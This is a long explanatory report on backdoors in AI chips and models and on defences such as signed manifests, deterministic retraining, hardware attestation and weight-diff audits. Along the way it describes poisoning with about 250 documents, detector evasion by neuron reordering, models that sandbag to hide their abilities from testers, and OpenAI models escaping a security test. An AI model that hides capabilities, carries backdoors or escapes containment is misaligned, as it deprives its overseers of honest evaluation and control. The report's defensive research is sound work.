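This is a good reason for a chip maker not to build a kill switch. NVIDIA also has a strong commercial motive not to, since it could lose customers everywhere if a backdoor were proven. Neither reason shows whether an H20 contains a backdoor. A Chinese laboratory could photograph a few chips, but without a trusted design file it would have nothing to compare the images with.

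### Checking where a chip is

The tracking proposals that worried China became the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military.

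Under the version of the bill the committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would require exporters to adopt security mechanisms. These could include on-site inspections, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Only the location trackers would rely on the chip itself.

The method that supporters favour times a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, that send a message to the chip and measure how long the answer takes. Since nothing travels faster than light,

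greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 30 milliseconds to get there and back. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

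A smuggler could still leave another machine near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. The chip therefore has to sign its answer with a secret key, and the check no longer works if someone extracts that key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. It also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to detect a move from Singapore to Beijing, but not a move to the data centre next door. The method also can't show who is renting the chip.

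### Whether a location check is a backdoor

A documented check that the chip's owner installs and can see running is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it is neither hidden nor activated by a secret trigger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the check needs only a software update, cannot read the owner's data and cannot switch the chip off. It also quotes NVIDIA as saying that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. But a check that the law requires is not optional, and an owner who could freely change the software could also defeat the check.

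The Fund overstates its case when it claims the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring one, so companies remain free to build them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reads a draft more favourably, as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

Opponents worry about what the bill could lead to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that it would also order officials to study further mechanisms, including some that check what a chip is computing, slow it down or switch it off. A mechanism installed on every exported chip would be an attractive target for attackers, and a flaw in it would affect all of those chips. Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. China could reasonably see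 a location check as a first step towards giving Washington control over the chips, even though the check itself would give it none.

The two sides also disagree about whether the technology works. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, objects to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the idea of chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

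On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors. This supports the Chinese regulator's claim that the tracking technology is mature, but not the claim about remote shutdown. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool relies on work only on newer generations of chip than the H20.

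In December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Act and other chip bills for the first time, according to news relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. By 9 December, the House had put the Act into its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

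### American reliance on Chinese models

The US government's suspicions of Chinese models resemble China's suspicions of American chips. In their joint report of November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models.

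None of these recommendations depends on anyone having found a backdoor. Caution with critical systems is reasonable because Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and current audits and detectors cannot establish that a model is free of backdoors. Removing a backdoor would also be expensive if a company had built its products on the model for years before discovering it.

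Companies also have good reasons to use these models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. A company can run them on its own computers, where nobody outside can alter them. It can also examine their weights, which it cannot do with a rented American model. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July intrusion after commercial models refused its requests. An American model trained on the open web could also contain a backdoor that an outsider planted.

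### DeepSeek and insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published something closer to direct evidence in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Its researchers ran DeepSeek R1 on their own machines, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding details, such as the customer's location or type of business, and ran each combination five times. Severe security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs written without any of these details and in 27.2 per cent of those written for an industrial control system in Tibet.

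R1 also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a plan for a full answer before it refused.

The refusals are hard to attribute to chance, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence. Running 50 tasks five times produced 250 programs for each version of the details, so the two percentages correspond to roughly 48 and 68 flawed programs. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 35 comparisons, and the researchers could make 120 comparisons with the plain prompt. But they also reported more flaws with other politically sensitive subjects, which makes pure chance less likely.

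CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require models to follow the official line, and training a model to avoid certain subjects may teach it negative associations that also make its code worse. The behavior would also make a poor weapon, since it produces about eight more flawed programs per hundred and occurs only if the user mentions Tibet. But Chinese state hackers regularly target Tibetan and Uyghur groups and would benefit from flaws in those groups' software. Only DeepSeek's unpublished training records might show whether the flaw was deliberate.

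### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also designated an American developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

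That argument has some force for an army. Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves, and it had already told the Pentagon which uses it opposed. If a later version performed worse in those uses, the Pentagon's testers might not notice, just as the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* missed models that were hiding their abilities. The harm to a commander would be the same whether the company had acted from conscience or malice.

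But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and tried to write them into a contract, which would be unusual for a company planning covert sabotage. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case decided in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

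The ruling is not evidence that Claude contains a backdoor. Every developer can influence the models it trains, so the majority's reasoning would apply to any company that replaced Anthropic. The same reasoning would also justify another country's rejection of American models, or China's rejection of NVIDIA's chips.

### What either side could prove

To prove that a maker planted a backdoor, an accuser has to present the product, show what triggers the behaviour and rule out an accident. An extra chip on a Supermicro board would have met most of that standard, because nobody adds one by mistake. A language model can write insecure code by accident, so an accuser would also need records of how the developer trained it.

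A maker would find it even harder to prove its innocence. NVIDIA could show inspectors its designs, but they would also need to confirm that the factory followed them and that later firmware updates were harmless. Even if DeepSeek published all its training data, a reader might miss poisoned examples that look as ordinary as those in *Phantom Transfer*. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of network, examining the weights cannot show whether there is a backdoor.

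Governments can refuse to buy a product without such proof, either because its maker could change it later or because replacing it would take too long. A supplier can answer those concerns more easily than an accusation of sabotage, for example by letting the customer keep a fixed copy of the model and approve every update.

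## Records of origin, signatures and clean copies

A customer who keeps a fixed copy of a model needs to confirm that the developer released it, and would like to know how the developer made it. Records can help with both without anyone having to understand the weights. Each kind of record covers only part of the supply chain, so whether it helps depends on where the attacker got in.

### Hashes and signatures

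A file's hash changes if anyone alters a single weight. A hash posted beside the download gives little protection, however, because an intruder who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature makes the substitution much harder. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, describes the procedure:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and the files that split text into tokens.
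2. The developer puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The customer checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the developer they meant to trust.
4. The customer computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

This detects any change made to the files after the developer signs them, even by the hub itself. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a customer with a signed model could have checked it independently. The third step matters because an impostor can sign too. Mithril could have put its own valid signature on PoisonGPT, but not EleutherAI's.

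A signature protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, which an attacker can then alter. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would reveal those changes.

Suppose a developer's web crawler collects 250 poisoned documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, that many were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The developer unknowingly trains a model on them, then hashes and signs the finished checkpoint, which the hub stores unchanged. The customer confirms that the signature is valid and belongs to the right developer, and that every hash matches. These checks all work correctly but miss the backdoor, because the signature shows only that nobody changed the model after the developer signed it.

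An insider can get the same result by swapping the checkpoint just before the developer signs it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing standard, has worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face. Signatures help only if somebody checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up this check by hand on the servers that run models.

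### Compressed copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed copy made by a third party. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The third party can sign the compressed file, but its signature shows only who made the file, not whether they compressed the original faithfully. To check that, someone has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

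In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for a common compressed format, 198 of which contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. All left out details of the software build, such as compiler and arithmetic settings, for which the format has no field. Better records would help considerably. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor.

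An approximate match would be much weaker evidence. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit. Even an exact match offers no protection if somebody prepared the original weights so that compression activates a backdoor, because an honest compression and the check then both produce the same backdoored file.

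### Training logs and lists of components

A signed training log covers earlier stages. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the log records the hashes of the dataset, the starting weights, the settings and the final weights. If an insider later replaces any of these, its hash no longer matches the one in the log.

Banerjee and Aarne consider recording every training step, including the weights before and after it, the batch of examples and the random seeds. They expect storage to be a serious obstacle. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, one snapshot takes 140 gigabytes, and 100,000 snapshots would take 14 petabytes.

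Once somebody identifies a poisoned page, the developer can use a log of training data to look up which models trained on it. The log does not stop the 250 poisoned documents, because it would list them correctly among billions of others.

Customers rarely see such logs, but a supplier can give them an AI bill of materials, which lists the system's components as a food label lists ingredients. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended contents for these lists in May, including hashes of models and datasets, the origin of the data, and the supporting software and hardware. A list for Composer 2 would name Kimi K2.5 as the model it came from. If anyone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, companies could search their lists to see which of their products were affected. The list can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has found, and a dishonest supplier can leave components out.

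Even a list made in good faith will have gaps. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and want suppliers to record such gaps explicitly. Of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6 per cent had a named base model and 7.1 per cent had a named training dataset.

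The G7 guidance is voluntary. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 other agencies issued broader guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which also applies to AI software. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring technical documentation of a system's components, training methods and data sources, but it doesn't require a bill of materials. In June, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) described the Act's parallel obligations as binding once they take effect. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments first require suppliers to track their components and answer questions about them, then demand full lists once industry has agreed on what the lists should contain.

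### Repeating the training

A false entry in a training log can carry a valid signature. The most direct way to check the log is to repeat the training and compare the weights, but repeated runs seldom match bit for bit. Different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and they generate different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which the model sees its training examples. Each small difference affects the next step, so the two sets of weights drift apart. An auditor who gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering.

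Earlier methods therefore accepted approximate matches or checked only some of the steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that these checks can miss a backdoor that needs only a few poisoned examples. Suppose that a dishonest trainer adds poison in 10 of 100,000 steps, and an auditor exactly repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is

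1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the sources of disagreement between machines. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, using software that adds numbers in a fixed order, applies the same rounding rules on every machine, and computes each random number from the seed and a position in a sequence. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every hundred training steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA graphics card, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits.

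Repeating the whole run on one such machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until every step is covered. This would expose hidden data and unrecorded changes to the weights. Because auditors can recompute the random numbers, it should also rule out tampering with them, which the Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires. Poison in the published data would still pass these checks, although anyone could search for it.

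Few commercial developers would publish all their data. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was produced by training on that dataset, and later answers auditors' questions about the data. But according to *OVIG* (2026), current proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models.

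Other methods take less work but provide weaker evidence. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional repeats of some steps. The method can check whether the trainer used or left out particular data, and was tested on models with 100 million to two billion weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. Its auditor repeats selected parts of the training, but needs access to the checkpoints and data for those parts.

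### Attestation by the hardware

A customer who rents a model can't compute the hash of the copy on the supplier's machine, but hardware attestation could do this for them. A protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and the customer compares the statement with the model they approved. This catches an operator who serves a different model. Banerjee and Aarne also want attestation to cover the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, because an attacker could hide a trigger there.

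The attestation will still be correct if the approved model already contains a backdoor. The customer also has to trust the chip, because a hardware Trojan in its signing circuit, or a thief with its secret key, could produce false attestations.

Attestation is harder to use during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

### Subtracting the base model

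A trusted copy of the original model makes some backdoors much easier to find. If a supplier claims to offer an unmodified copy, its hash should match the original's. If it doesn't, the customer can subtract one set of weights from the other. For a copy edited with Lazarus, the difference would be zero everywhere except in a few neurons.

A fine-tuned model is harder to check because nearly every weight has changed. If fine-tuning shifts a billion weights by about 0.0001 each and an attacker shifts 5,000 of them by 0.1, the attacker's changes are easy to spot because they are a thousand times larger than the rest. But a backdoor planted through fine-tuning is spread over many small changes, and the inspector has to work out what they do.

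Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores were of little use, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base gave similar rankings. Khilar therefore compared each score with its normal range:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

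In two small models, the token with the highest z score was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, but doesn't require running the suspect model. It failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep this score low. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their normal accuracy was unchanged.

Comparing how the two models behave can catch attackers who evade a comparison of their weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested both approaches. Its best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker could defeat this method by reordering the network's neurons, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the method subtract unrelated weights. The methods that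 compare the models' internal activity and outputs still worked after the reordering. They failed when the attacker trained the model to avoid words related to the backdoor on clean inputs, but that training did not affect the comparison of weights.

A language model might interpret the differences, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model one page listing the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most. He could not show that it did better than a short script that applied fixed rules to the same page, and the language model found no backdoors in adapters.

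All these comparisons require the right base model, which most pages on Hugging Face don't name. The base must also be clean:

(base + old backdoor + fine-tuning) − (base + old backdoor) = fine-tuning

Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 would show what Cursor changed, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in Kimi K2.5.

### Trusting the record keeper

One objection is that all these records only move trust from the product to whoever keeps the records. An attack in May 2026 supports this objection. The attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project, each with a validly signed record of its origin. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they got their code into TanStack's automatic build system and took the signing credential from the system's memory. The records correctly named the project's own repository and build process.

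SLSA, a framework that grades such records, has a stricter level that requires the build platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing keys. That would have blocked this attack, but customers would then have to trust whoever runs the platform.

The objection is correct, but moving trust can still make an attack harder. If independent groups rebuild a package on their own machines, an attacker who controls only the original build system will produce a file that doesn't match theirs. To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to compromise all of them, or a tool they share, such as Thompson's compiler. Open-1B makes the same kind of check possible for training.

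Records can also provide evidence that isn't in the weights, such as who added the data that caused a strange behaviour. If a signed claim turns out to be false, the signature ties it to a particular key, which gives customers a reason to stop trusting the key's owner.

### Four layers of protection

Because no single method is reliable enough, Banerjee and Aarne propose using four together. Infrastructure security is meant to keep attackers out of the developer's systems, for example by requiring several people to approve a new model before release. Data auditing involves checking data for poison and recording where the data came from. Model auditing would involve testing every major checkpoint for backdoors, using both black-box and white-box methods. AI control is meant to limit the harm, during use, from any backdoor that survives the other three.

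A hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens illustrates the limits of data filters. If planting a backdoor takes 250 poisoned documents, or 287,000 tokens, and a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poison, an attacker needs to supply 250,000 documents. These would contain 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the training data. The need for so many documents could stop a lone attacker but probably not a government.

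Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should try to break into AI companies' systems, with the companies' consent, while specialist firms try to poison models on separate test equipment.
- NIST should write voluntary security standards, with levels that range from defending against small criminal teams to defending against governments with a thousand staff and a billion dollars.
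- The Department of Homeland Security should run a centre where AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks.
- Government research agencies should fund work on detecting backdoors, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

The first would provide badly needed evidence of how well real companies' defences work, especially as most published experiments use small models and simplified training. Banerjee and Aarne weaken their case for urgency by presenting DeepSeek R1 as a confirmed example of poisoning, which it is not. They acknowledge that all four approaches are underdeveloped and that many of the security measures would slow developers down.

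### Limiting what an agent may do

Parts of the fourth approach can work without detecting the backdoor. Suppose a company lets a coding agent edit one project, gives it no passwords, allows it to contact only a few approved internet addresses, and requires a person to approve every release. The backdoors described by Hu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues could not download the attacker's program, whatever the trigger and however the attacker had hidden it. The backdoor described by Zhan and colleagues would have no credentials to send.

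These limits do not stop an agent from doing harm through its assigned work. A coding agent must be able to write code, so it can still introduce a subtle security hole, and an AI adviser with a secret loyalty needs no special permissions to give slanted advice. Banerjee and Aarne suggest having models from different developers check each other's work, which would help unless the models were trained on the same poisoned data.

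Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, because many coding tasks require it to install packages or look things up online. The software that enforces the limits can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from their security test in July. But engineers can read that software and test it with a hostile program in place of the model, so they don't have to find a backdoor's trigger to learn whether the limits work.
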